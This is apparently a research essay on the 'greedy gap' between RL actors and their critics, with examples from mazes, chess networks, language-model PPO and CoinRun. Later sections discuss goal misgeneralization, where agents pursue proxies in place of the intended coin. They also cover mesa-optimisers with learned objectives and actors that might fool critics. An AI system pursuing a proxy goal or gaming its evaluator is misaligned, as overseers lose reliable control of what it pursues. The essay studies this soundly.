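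| States | All open positions on a grid with spacing 0.25, reported both evenly and weighted by how often the agent visits them |
| Goals | The commanded goal, and 100 states from stored experience |
| Value estimate | φ(s,a)·ψ(g), with actor and critic from the same checkpoint |
| Rule | Hard maximum for the actor's mean action, soft-greedy for its full distribution |
| Temperature | The value in the actor's loss at that checkpoint |
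| Search | A 41-by-41 grid of actions, then gradient ascent from the ten best |
| Measure | Greedy gap, normalised by the gap of a random action |
| Stages | Early training, just before the first success, just after it, and once success is reliable, in eight training runs |

In an 11-by-11 maze, the grid has at most 1,936 positions. Scoring 1,681 actions at each position takes about 3.3 million critic evaluations per goal and checkpoint, which is practical because the networks are small. This would be harder for some newer agents. *Three Steps at a Time* (2026) describes a contrastive critic that scores a sequence of actions. For a sequence of three actions with two numbers each, an equally fine grid of actions would have 4.8 billion points.

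Comparing the gap for the commanded goal with the gap for stored goals tests whether the actor generalises. If the gap is small for stored goals but large for the commanded one, the actor has learned to follow the critic for stored goals but not for the goal that directs its exploration.

The agent adjusts its temperature to keep the actor's entropy near a target of zero. A continuous action can still be random at zero entropy. For example, a bell curve over two numbers with equal spread has zero entropy when each has a standard deviation of about 0.24. Sampled actions can therefore differ noticeably from the highest-rated action even if training has worked perfectly. Morisse's actor had almost no randomness left, so the tester should record the actual spread rather than infer it from the target.

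The tester should also check how the code scales the embeddings. Bastankhah and colleagues describe embeddings of length 1, which Theorem 2 requires, but they also report using the code and default settings of Liu and colleagues, who didn't scale theirs. The raw gap means something different in each case, though the normalised gap is easier to compare.

Checkpoints should be timed from each run's first success, because at a fixed number of steps some agents would still be exploring while others could already reach the goal. The gap between the actor's choice and the action the critic rates highest may well be largest before the first success, when the critic keeps lowering the similarity between recently visited places and the goal, and its highest-rated action keeps changing. Training a copy of the actor against the frozen critic would show how much of the gap comes from the actor lagging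 behind these changes.

The same runs can test the alignment assumption. The tester lets the agent continue from a sample of states and actions, adds up the discounted goal similarity of the states that follow, and checks whether the critic's scores put the actions in the same order. This is worth checking because, in Singh's simple maze task, contrastive critics with embeddings of length 1 had a rank correlation of only 0.23 with the reference critics, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. That correlation reflects how well the scores rank actions by their usefulness for the real goal, whereas the explanation requires the scores to track goal similarity, even where that similarity is misleading.

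A normalised gap near 1 for the commanded goal before the first success would seriously weaken the explanation, because the critic would score the actor's choices no better than random ones in the period when its scores are supposed to guide them. The explanation would still be weak if the gap were small after the first success, because returning to a known goal is much easier to explain than finding it.

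If the gap were moderate, say 0.3, the tester would need to run a replacement test, which compares the rooms the actor visits with those a soft-greedy search visits from the same checkpoint. If the rooms are the same, the critic predicts the agent's exploration well enough despite the gap. Otherwise, an explanation based on the critic alone gives the wrong prediction.

### Is an approximate actor enough?

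Bastankhah and colleagues could reasonably reply that their explanation doesn't require the agent to choose the highest-rated action every time. It concerns which regions the agent explores, and many small errors in direction can cancel out over a run. They also observed the predicted pattern with a simulated robot arm, which moved towards regions of high goal similarity and went elsewhere after the similarity there fell.

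The process may correct some of the actor's errors. Suppose two rooms both have a goal similarity of 0.8, and the actor keeps visiting only one of them. Training lowers that room's similarity to 0.3, while the unvisited room stays at 0.8. The gap is now 0.5, so the loss pushes the actor toward the unvisited room more strongly than before. An actor that responds only weakly to the critic may therefore still explore everything, but more slowly.

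Two further experiments suggest that the actor's choices have to favour goal-like states to some extent but needn't be the best ones. Agents that learned only from the runs of another single-goal agent still solved the task consistently, so the experience doesn't have to come from the learner's own choices. But when the tabular model pursued a new random goal in each run, the similarity of visited states didn't fall to zero and the agent often got trapped in small regions.

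The self-correction can fail if the actor is stuck on a local peak, because a higher score elsewhere doesn't change the slope at its current action. This may have happened to the continuous agent. When Liu and colleagues gave it an impossible goal, it seemed to head for the goal and get stuck, leaving a fair part of the maze unexplored. The tabular model eventually covered the whole maze when Bastankhah and colleagues gave it a goal that didn't exist. The trained actor may explain this difference, but the agents also differ in their embeddings and their goals. Measuring the greedy gap where the continuous agent gets stuck would show whether the critic rated a way out higher than the action the actor took.

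Bastankhah and colleagues propose keeping an agent out of unsafe areas by changing those areas' embeddings. An approximately greedy actor is less satisfactory for this use. If it enters a forbidden room by mistake once in every 1,000 steps, about 10% of 100-step runs will include a violation, even though the room would look almost empty on a map of the agent's visits. A test of this use should count entries into the room and report the largest greedy gaps near its doorways.

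## Board-game networks and language models

With continuous actions, a search may miss the action the critic rates highest. A chess position has only about 30 legal moves, so a tester can score them all and compute the greedy gap exactly. Language models also choose from a finite list of tokens (words or parts of words), but many have no critic to test against.

### Scoring every legal move

AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and its open-source counterpart Leela Chess Zero each use a network with two outputs. The policy output gives every legal move a probability. The value output estimates the result of the game, in recent Leela networks as probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss for the side to move. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, combine these into one score:

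v(s) = P(win) + ½ P(draw)

This is a critic for states, so finding the greedy move takes a one-step look-ahead, for which the rules of chess provide an exact model. The tester plays each legal move a on a copy of the board and evaluates the resulting position s′. It is then the opponent's turn, so the move's value is

Q(s,a) = 1 − v(s′)

Suppose the best move leaves the opponent with a 10% chance of winning and a 30% chance of drawing. Then v(s′) is 0.25 and the move's value is 0.75. If the policy output's top-ranked move has a value of 0.60, the greedy gap is 0.15. Moves that end the game get their value from the rules. A test of 3,000 positions takes about 90,000 evaluations.

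In winning positions, there may be more than one greedy move. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained networks to predict the assessments of Stockfish, a leading chess engine (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). When several moves had values near 100%, their agent sometimes switched between winning plans and failed to win. The greedy gap handles such ties better than the agreement rate, because the gap is zero whichever tied move the agent chooses.

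The value output's estimate also depends on who plays the rest of the game. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) uses a network trained on human games, so its value output estimates the result if play continues as humans would play. AlphaZero's value output learns from games in which a search chose the moves, so it estimates results for a stronger player than the policy output alone.

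### What the policy output imitates

That search is Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations one at a time. In each position it follows the move with the highest score

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through move a, P(a) is the probability the policy output gives that move, n(a) is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits, and c is a constant. Training fits the policy output to each move's share of the visits and the value output to the game's final result. *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning* (Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues, 2023) points out that the loss has a separate term for each output but no term that keeps the two consistent.

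Visit shares favour moves with high search values, but they also depend on the existing policy. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that they approximate the distribution y that maximises

Σ y(a)Q(a) − λ · KL(P, y), with λ = c√N / (k + N)

where k is the number of legal moves and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) describes this distribution as the one that makes all the moves' selection scores equal. The search always visits the move with the highest score, and the visit shrinks that move's bonus, so the scores tend to even out. Setting Q(a) + λP(a)/y(a) to the same number α for every move gives

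y(a) = λP(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α is chosen so that the shares add up to 1.

Suppose there are two moves. The policy output gives the first a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.2, but their search values are 0.5 and 0.6. With c = 1, the better move's share of the visits is approximately:

| Visits in the search | λ | Share of the better move |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.185 | 32% |
| 600 | 0.041 | 71% |
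| 10,000 | 0.010 | 92% |

After 25 visits, a policy output that perfectly matched its training target would still choose the worse move. Grupen and colleagues used 25 simulations per move for tic-tac-toe. The Leela network in Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), *Chessformer*, learned from games with 600 simulations per move.

The two outputs can also differ because search values draw on positions several moves ahead, while the one-step test uses only the position after the next move. If the value output is too low for the position just after a sacrifice but accurate for later positions, the sacrifice may score well in the search and poorly in the one-step test. The policy output also has the errors of any amortized policy, because one network must approximate the search in every position.

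A tester can tell these causes apart by running the search and comparing its most-visited move with the policy output's top move and the one-step greedy move. If the search's move matches only the one-step greedy move, the policy output has failed to imitate its target. If it matches the policy output's move instead, the target itself differs from the one-step greedy move.

### Playing by policy and playing by value

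Ruoss et al. and Monroe et al. had the same networks play in two ways, choosing either the move the policy output ranked highest or the move with the best value after a one-step look-ahead. They measured strength in Elo points, a rating scale on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%. They also tested the networks on 10,000 chess puzzles.

| Network | Elo, policy | Elo, value | Puzzles solved, policy | Puzzles solved, value |
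|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (2024 test) | 1777 | 1992 | 56.1% | 82.0% |
| Leela T82 (2024 test) | 2292 | 2418 | 88.6% | 95.9% |
| Older Leela network (2026 test) | 2096 | 2168 | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| Leela Chessformer (2026 test) | 2374 | 2466 | 93.5% | 97.2% |

Choosing moves by value was stronger than choosing them by policy in all four cases, by 72 to 215 points. This replacement test, which has an exact maximum, shows that the policy move isn't always the one with the highest value estimate. The puzzles give a minimum rate of disagreement, because if only one way of playing solves a puzzle, the two must have differed on some move. That happened in at least 25.9% of puzzles for AlphaZero and 3.7% for the Chessformer network.

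Part of the advantage of choosing by value comes from extra computation. The network runs once per legal move, which Monroe and colleagues count as 20 times as much computation as choosing by policy, and it evaluates the positions that the moves lead to. The policy output is based on the current position alone. A robot's critic that scores state-action pairs directly doesn't have this advantage over the actor.

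The amount of training data also matters. Ruoss and colleagues trained three small networks and tested them on chess puzzles. The network trained to predict the value of each move solved 83.3%, the one trained to predict the value of each position solved 77.5%, and the one trained to predict Stockfish's best move solved 65.7%. But the largest dataset had 15.3 billion move values and only about 530 million positions. Training all three networks on equal amounts of data largely confirmed that the move-value network led because it had more data.

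### Where the two outputs disagree

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, applied a Leela network's policy output to its intermediate layers and collected 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer ranked the right move first but the final layer didn't. In 97.0% of these puzzles, the value output rated the position after the right move above the position after the move the policy output chose. The policy output therefore had a positive greedy gap in at least that share of them. Because the sample included only puzzles that the policy output got wrong, this figure doesn't measure how often the two outputs disagree overall.

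The right move was a sacrifice in 87.3% of these puzzles, and in 68.3% the policy output chose a quiet move instead. Changing the network's internal activity to weaken its tendency towards safe play recovered 71.7% of the solutions. Sandmann and colleagues also found that the policy output's training target would put almost all its weight on the right move, so the network failed to learn its target in these positions. Miłosz and colleagues blame the target more, arguing that visit counts are a noisy guide to the best move for a player without search. Both causes can contribute, and the three-way comparison of policy, search and value on ordinary positions would show which is more common.

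Miłosz and colleagues tried to improve the policy output of the Chessformer network by training it on the value output's estimates. The network played itself without search, and its updates used the temporal-difference error, adapted to alternating turns:

A(s,a) = [1 − v(s′)] − v(s)

After 2,000 updates on 1,024 positions each, the best version gained about 17 Elo points, compared with 92 from choosing moves by value in Monroe and colleagues' tests. The 17-point gain may be an overestimate, because it is the best result from many settings.

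Two features of the training limited how greedy the policy could become. A penalty kept it close to the original policy, and each update gave credit only to moves that the policy sampled. The policy samples a move with a probability of 0.1% about once in 1,000 visits to a position, so even if that move has a high value, the value may hardly ever affect training. The original network ranked the right move second in 71% of the puzzles it failed. Training recovered many of these near misses, but no solutions that the original policy gave a probability below about 5%.

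Miłosz and colleagues trained another network only on puzzles. It solved 96.8% of them, up from 93.9%, but its Elo rating fell by 258 points. A test of greedy choice that uses only puzzles could therefore be a poor guide to ordinary play.

Grupen and colleagues measured disagreement between AlphaZero's search policy and its value output in small games with known solutions. They gave each move a probability proportional to exp(v), where v is the value after that move, and computed the divergence of the search policy from these probabilities. In positions selected because the value output was badly wrong, the average divergence was 1.41 for tic-tac-toe on a four-by-four board and 0.98 for Connect Four.

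These numbers overstate the disagreement about which move is best. Suppose one of four moves wins, with a value of 1, and the others lose, with a value of −1. The formula gives the winning move a probability of only 71%, so a search policy that always plays it has a divergence of 0.34, even though both give that move the highest probability. The search policy also differs from the raw policy output. In a later version of the work, *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023), the policy output played tic-tac-toe imperfectly without search, although the full program played perfectly.

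When Grupen and colleagues started training games from random positions, the value output became almost free of large errors, but the divergence in ordinary tic-tac-toe increased. Choosing some training moves by a one-step look-ahead with the value output cut the divergence by about half.

### The critic in language-model training

Developers often fine-tune language models with PPO. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A reward model, usually trained on human preferences, scores the finished text. As elsewhere in PPO, the critic estimates only V(s), which here is the expected return if the current model completes the text.

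A language model can write text without its critic, so most developers discard the critic after training, as Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023) describe in *Don't throw away your value model!* If the critic was kept, a tester can check exactly whether the model chooses the token the critic rates highest, by appending each token in the vocabulary to the text and running the critic on each result. This takes tens of thousands of evaluations per position, which is too slow for writing text but practical for a test on a few hundred positions.

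The highest critic value is the wrong standard for this test, because PPO for language models usually subtracts a penalty of β log(π(a|s)/π₀(a|s)) for each token, where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning. With the critic's values fixed and no discounting, the best policy is

π(a|s) ∝ π₀(a|s) · exp(V(s′)/β)

where s′ is the text with token a added. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1, the critic values the results at 1.0 and 1.1, and β is 0.1. The best policy still makes the first token 2.2 times as likely as the second, despite its lower critic value.

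### When the critic guides the text

Liu, Cohen and colleagues kept the critic and used it in a Monte Carlo tree search over possible continuations. The policy proposes tokens, the critic scores the partial texts they lead to, and the visit counts determine the next token. In one task, the model had to continue a negative prompt positively, or a positive prompt negatively. The table shows how often the text had the desired sentiment:

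| Method | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 52.4% | 65.3% |
| Critic chooses among 50 finished texts | 51.5% | 65.6% |
| Tree search with the critic | 86.7% | 91.1% |

The critic evidently contained useful information that the policy wasn't using. Choosing among finished texts gave almost no benefit, so the improvement depended on using the critic on incomplete text. The search used 50 simulations per token, which makes text generation up to about 100 times slower.

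In a chatbot task, Liu, Cohen and colleagues took the policy's most likely tokens, scored each with the critic and sampled the next token according to those scores alone. The average reward fell from 1.72 to 0.89, whereas tree search raised it slightly to 1.75. The single-token method ignores the policy's probabilities for those tokens, which the formula for the best policy includes. It also has no look-ahead to correct small errors in the critic. Because the method samples, its low reward doesn't show how well always choosing the highest-scored token would work.

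### Training without a critic

Some methods don't train a critic that could be tested. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected texts. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has the model write several answers to the same prompt. It calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two successful answers get an advantage of +1 and the others get −1. In basic GRPO, every token in an answer receives the same advantage.

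PPO compares each return with a baseline from its critic, while GRPO uses the average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt. GRPO computes this average for each prompt during training, so nothing remains afterwards that could rate an alternative token. A reward model or answer checker may still exist, but it scores finished answers and doesn't estimate how a partial one will turn out.

A tester can estimate those prospects by adding each candidate token to the text and letting the model finish it many times. With 100 completions, an estimated success rate near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. This shows whether the model's choices are greedy for the true Q-function of its own policy, but not whether they follow a value estimate inside the model.

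### Acting on stated values

Another option is to ask a language model to write down its estimates and see whether it acts on them. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, did this with a bandit task, in which the model repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average rewards. They told Gemma2 27B, a model released in 2024, to use the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which adds a bonus to the average reward of buttons that the player has rarely tried. In a standard form, the score of a button pressed n times in t presses is

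average reward + √(2 ln t / n)

Suppose that after 12 presses one button has averaged 0.6 over ten presses and another has averaged 0.5 over two. Their scores are about 1.3 and 2.1, so the algorithm picks the second button.

The model played 64 games of 50 steps and could write up to 2,048 tokens of reasoning per step. Schmied and colleagues counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest score in its calculation matched the true one. It was correct in 87% of cases. Even then, the model pressed that button only 21% of the time, and 58% of the time it pressed the best button among those it had already tried. (The paper's introduction gives the second figure as 64%.)

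By these definitions, the two choices differ only when the highest score belongs to an untried button. The result therefore mainly shows that the model explores too little, not that it generally fails to act on its calculations. In a separate experiment, making Gemma2 27B try every button at the start brought its performance close to that of the UCB algorithm. Gemma2 is much weaker than the leading models of 2026, so these percentages may not apply to them.

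Schmied and colleagues call the model "greedy" for the very choices that depart from its highest calculated score. The word has a third meaning in text generation:

| Context | Meaning of "greedy" |
|---|---|
| Actor and critic | Taking the action with the highest critic value |
| Schmied and colleagues' bandit task | Pressing the best button among those already tried |
| Text generation | Choosing the most likely next token |

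A language model that always writes its most likely token can have a large greedy gap under its critic. In an example from Liu, Cohen and colleagues, the task was to write a positive sentence. The most likely next word led to a negative one, and tree search with the critic chose a different word.

A value estimate that a language model states in text is weaker evidence of its own values than a critic's output would be. Training fits a critic to returns and uses it to update the policy. A stated number may change with the wording of the prompt, and training may not have rewarded its accuracy. In the bandit task, the scores came from an algorithm named in the instructions, so they don't show how the model itself would value the buttons.

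Unlike the estimates of a discarded critic, the scores a model states in its reasoning are available to it before it acts. A tester can check whether they affect its choice by swapping the scores of two buttons in the written reasoning and letting the model continue from there. If the choice doesn't change, the stated scores probably didn't determine it. If the model switches to the button that now has the higher score, the scores influence its action, though they may still be poor estimates of the reward.

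## Whether the agent pursues what its critic values

Researchers can test whether the scores in a model's written reasoning guide its actions by swapping those scores. Most actor-critic agents produce no written reasoning, but researchers can change the environment so that the actor's usual route leads away from the place the critic values most. In the best-known experiment of this kind, the actor walked past that place every time. The result is relevant to a wider dispute about whether anyone can infer a trained agent's goal from its value estimates.

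### The coin and the wall

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the player starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents on levels that all had the coin at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin, which also ended the level. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level. They still got past the obstacles, so they had kept their skills but were using them to pursue something other than the coin. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*.

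They then compared the critic's average values on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Maps of the pixels that most affected the critic's output highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

So far the actor and the critic seem to agree, since both favour the end of the level. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The critic gave its highest value to the spot just before the wall, and its values fell once the agent passed through. The agent nevertheless reached the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases. If it had a 2.6% chance of stopping each time, it would get through 114 cases without stopping only 5% of the time, so stopping must be rare if it happens at all.

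Langosco and colleagues conclude that the actor and critic had learned different substitutes for the coin, with the actor moving right and the critic valuing being at the wall. They argue that an actor that generalised in line with its critic would stay at the wall or go back to it.

### What PPO's critic is for

That argument is open to a serious objection. Langosco and colleagues describe the actor as learning to optimise the critic's value function, which is true of DDPG but misleading for PPO. PPO's actor uses the critic's forecast of the return only as a baseline, so its loss does not train it to seek out states with high forecasts.

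Early in training, the critic might forecast a return of 2 when the agent is one step from the coin on a training level. The agent steps right, earns 10 and ends the level, so the temporal-difference error is 10 − 2 = 8, and the update makes stepping right much more likely. Late in training, the forecast might be 9.9, so the same step has an error of only 0.1 and the actor barely changes. The high value next to the wall gives the agent no reason to stand still, because it is a correct forecast that the coin is one step away.

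A one-step look-ahead supports the same conclusion. On a training level, stepping right at the wall is worth 10, while waiting is worth about 9.89 (0.999 × 9.9, using Langosco and colleagues' discount factor of 0.999). The greedy action is therefore to step right, and an actor that had learned this perfectly might still do so when the coin was missing. If there is no coin, the wall is permeable, and the critic's value beyond it is 6, then stepping through is worth about 5.99 and waiting is still worth 9.89, so the actor's choice has a greedy gap of 3.9. The habit of stepping right at the wall explains why the agent enters it, but not why it keeps going on the other side instead of turning back.

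In this experiment, a map of the critic's values gave the wrong prediction of what the agent would pursue in a new situation. This doesn't show that PPO failed to train the actor properly. The actor and critic are small networks on top of a shared vision network, so this mismatch can occur even when both have the same visual features available. However, the far side of such a wall never appeared in training, so the low values there may reflect unfamiliar images.

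The actor and critic may generalise differently because they need different information. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that inspects parts on an assembly line. To act perfectly, the actor needs to distinguish only two situations, "accept this part" and "reject this part". The critic must predict the total reward, which also depends on how many parts are left. Similarly, an actor in CoinRun can succeed by going right and dodging obstacles, while a critic needs some sign of how close the end is, such as the wall.

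Garcin and colleagues measured this specialisation in PPO agents on Procgen, the collection of games that includes CoinRun. When the actor and critic had separate vision networks, the critic's carried 35% more information about which training level the agent was in than a shared network did, and the actor's carried 20% less. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports a related pattern in agents with shared networks. Agents trained on more levels had less accurate critics at the end of training but performed better on new levels, so an agent can have an accurate critic and an actor that generalises poorly.

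PPO's critic is a baseline and doesn't set a target for the actor, but it still influences what the actor learns. Garcin and colleagues also found that a separate critic biases the actor's updates in ways that make the critic's own forecasting task easier, which affects what data the agent collects.

### Later work on the same game

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask a better-trained agent for help whenever its own action probabilities showed uncertainty. The first agent rarely asked for help when it met a coin in the middle of a level. It made most of its requests at the far right wall, after it had already missed the coin.

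To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained helper networks to determine when the expert should take over. A helper given the game's images called the expert 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. A helper given only the agent's internal features called the expert 6.1% of the time with a coin and 13.4% without, and seemed to respond to ledges instead. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's features don't represent the coin. If so, no actor or critic that relies only on those features could make the coin a goal.

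Agents pursue the intended goal more reliably when their training is more varied. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, their agents became much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level also went for coins elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents needed more variation, and kept using location as a cue until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tested agents in a similar maze with the cheese in 122 positions, and they succeeded in more of these when the training levels were chosen by more advanced methods.

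The agent in *CoinRun* (2023) uses unlabelled images from the new levels to form two candidate reward functions, and a person can then pick the one that matches the coin. With that reward function, the agent goes back for a coin in a situation where the standard agent stays stuck at the end.

These remedies concern what the actor pursues. A permeable-wall test on agents trained with scattered coins could settle whether they also make the actor's choices match the critic's value estimates.

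### Is there an objective inside the agent?

One way to explain a trained agent is to say that it maximises an objective it acquired in training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, describe when this would be literally true. They call a system an *optimiser* if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. If a trained network does this, they call it a *mesa-optimiser* and its objective the *mesa-objective*.

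A system can produce an outcome without being an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it doesn't search for ways to do so. Hubinger and colleagues therefore distinguish the mesa-objective from the *behavioural objective*, which is whatever the system's actions appear to maximise.

Their account is attractive because it supports predictions about new situations. Suppose all the doors in an agent's training mazes are red, and the agent gets a reward for reaching a door. If it plans its route by searching for a way to reach red things, it will competently navigate to other red objects when the doors are blue. Someone could predict this from the agent's mesa-objective, but not from its training record alone.

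But this account is justified only if we can find a search in the agent. An ordinary actor produces its action in a single pass without consulting the critic, so the critic can't be its mesa-objective. Any mesa-objective must lie inside the actor's own network. An agent that scores candidate actions with its critic and takes the best meets the definition of an optimiser, although its programmers built in the search. Hubinger and colleagues say that the conditions under which training produces mesa-optimisers are poorly understood, and add in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. Langosco and colleagues say that their agents don't demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

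### Does training install a maximiser?

Some alignment researchers reject the view that a trained agent is a reward maximiser. They argue that a policy-gradient update, as in PPO, makes some actions more likely in some situations. Reward determines which ones, but the update doesn't give the network a representation of reward, let alone a desire for it.

This argument is strongest on selection. Training that selects for high reward need not produce an agent that seeks reward. In CoinRun's training levels, reward always came with touching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right, so selecting for any one of these selected equally for the others. We therefore can't tell from a high training score which of them the agent pursues. The experiments with moved coins and permeable walls fit this view well.

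The same researchers distinguish between using an evaluation and trying to maximize it. Someone who considers three plans for the evening and picks the one that sounds most fun is using an evaluation, but isn't searching all possible plans for the one that would produce the strongest feeling of "this sounds fun". Similarly, a critic's scores may shape an actor's habits without making the actor aim for high scores. Such an actor has no tendency to look for actions that fool the critic.

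The online discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target* includes the objection that the thesis fails even for policy-gradient methods, because of *meta-learning*, in which the trained network comes to run a learning algorithm. Suppose an agent with a memory trains on thousands of games in which a different button gives the reward each time. No fixed habit works, so the agent has to use the rewards it receives during a game to find the right button, and its policy then tracks reward quite literally.

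Some theorems also show that training in small problems ends with a policy that is optimal for the reward. The usual answer is that they require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which no robot or language model does. Pretraining raises a further difficulty, because a language model has read about rewards before any reinforcement learning begins, and an update could strengthen its existing reasoning about reward.

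The kind of algorithm is the most important limit on conclusions about whether agents choose the actions their critics rate highest. In DDPG and TD3, the actor's loss pushes it towards the critic's maximum. For those agents, the argument from policy gradients is a reason not to assume that the gap between the chosen action and the critic's highest-rated action is small, but it gives no reason to expect a large one.

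### Judging from behaviour alone

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, leave the internals aside. They ask whether an observer can predict a system better by supposing that it has a goal or by supposing that it reacts mechanically. They write M_g for the probability that a mixture of goal-seeking "agents" assigns to the observed actions, and M_d for the probability that a mixture of mechanical "devices" assigns to them. If the observer starts out undecided, Bayes' rule gives

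P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

In their test, a triangle moves around a grid that contains four coloured balloons. The agents in the mixture each head for one balloon but make mistakes at some unknown rate. The devices choose each move based on their last move and what is in front of them. When the triangle runs in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it is an agent is about 4 in a billion. When it takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that it could have reached in 36, the odds are about 98,000 to 1 that it is an agent, because reaching the balloon is hard to explain as the behaviour of a device, even with so many wasted moves.

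This result separates having a goal from maximising, so an actor with a sizeable greedy gap may still be easiest to understand as pursuing something. The method also doesn't require any internal search. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network of AlphaGo, a Go-playing program. The network reacts to each position without looking ahead, yet "it wants to win" is a far shorter description of it than a list of its weights.

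Langosco and colleagues applied the method to simulated paths on a grid. It assigned a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that always walked to the goal's old location was an agent, and about 0.07 for a policy that moved randomly when off its memorised route. They concede that sensible starting probabilities for the possible goals are hard to choose, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical in complex environments.

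A deeper problem is that several goals can fit the same behaviour. On CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin", "reach the wall" and "go right" predict almost the same actions, so watching the agent for longer wouldn't show which goal it has. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that two goals can be indistinguishable in training and lead to different behaviour elsewhere. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) adds that nobody can infer a reward function from behaviour without assuming something about how the agent plans. For example, an agent that walks away from the cheese might dislike cheese, or might like it and plan badly.

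Orseau and colleagues accept part of this, since they present their answer as relative to the observer's knowledge. The practical response is to test the agent in situations where the candidate goals would lead to different actions. Langosco and colleagues had to build a new kind of wall to do this, but they could then tell from behaviour alone that their actor was going right and not to the wall.

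### A value function for any policy

If the critic's values don't match the actor's behaviour, why not find values that do? For any deterministic policy π, define

Q̃(s,a) = 0 if a = π(s), and −1 otherwise

The policy takes the highest-valued action in every state, so its greedy gap is zero. The CoinRun actor is greedy with respect to this value function, and so is a robot that walks in circles or immediately falls over.

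Q̃ is also π's true Q-function for a task that gives a reward of 0 whenever the agent does what π would do and −1 whenever it does anything else. In that task, taking another action once and then returning to π lowers the return by exactly 1. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) proves more generally that every policy is optimal for some reward function, and that a deterministic policy can be the only optimal one. Hubinger and colleagues use the same construction to explain why a bottle cap's behavioural objective is uninteresting.

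Values can also be chosen to match a random policy. If a policy picks two actions with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, giving them values of τ log 0.7 and τ log 0.3 makes the soft-greedy formula return exactly those probabilities. An even simpler method is to value all actions equally. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any policy unless one adds assumptions about how the agent chooses among tied actions.

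The claim that an agent maximises its values is empty if those values are derived from the actions they are supposed to explain. It is informative only if the values have another source, such as a trained critic, whose loss ties its estimates to rewards and later states. The critic can therefore disagree with the actor, as it did in CoinRun. How independent the critic is varies, since some training methods also adjust it to favour the agent's own choices.

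Values inferred from behaviour can also have content if they predict behaviour that wasn't used to infer them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape in mazes, some with one goal and some with two goals in succession. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 runs for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects.

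Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled an agent's chance of choosing A over B as

1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

If two objects' scores differ by 1, the agent has a 73% chance of choosing the higher-scoring one. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the held-out pairs. An invented function with a separate value for every pair would fit the data at least as well but could not predict choices between new pairs. A set of 24 scores would fail to predict some choices if, for example, an agent preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

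These scores describe agents' tendency to choose some objects over others and don't come from the agents' critics. They also reflect earlier training, since preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. A value estimate fitted to the agent's latest task could miss these older preferences.

### Measuring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) proposes a measure of how strongly an agent pursues a goal. The measure is based on how well a soft-greedy policy for a candidate utility function predicts the agent's actions, using the temperature that fits best. Suppose one action is worth 1 and the other 0, and the agent takes the better one 80% of the time. The best-fitting soft-greedy policy also takes it 80% of the time. Its average log probability for the agent's choices is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing,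 and the score is the difference, 0.19. An agent that always took the better action would score 0.69.

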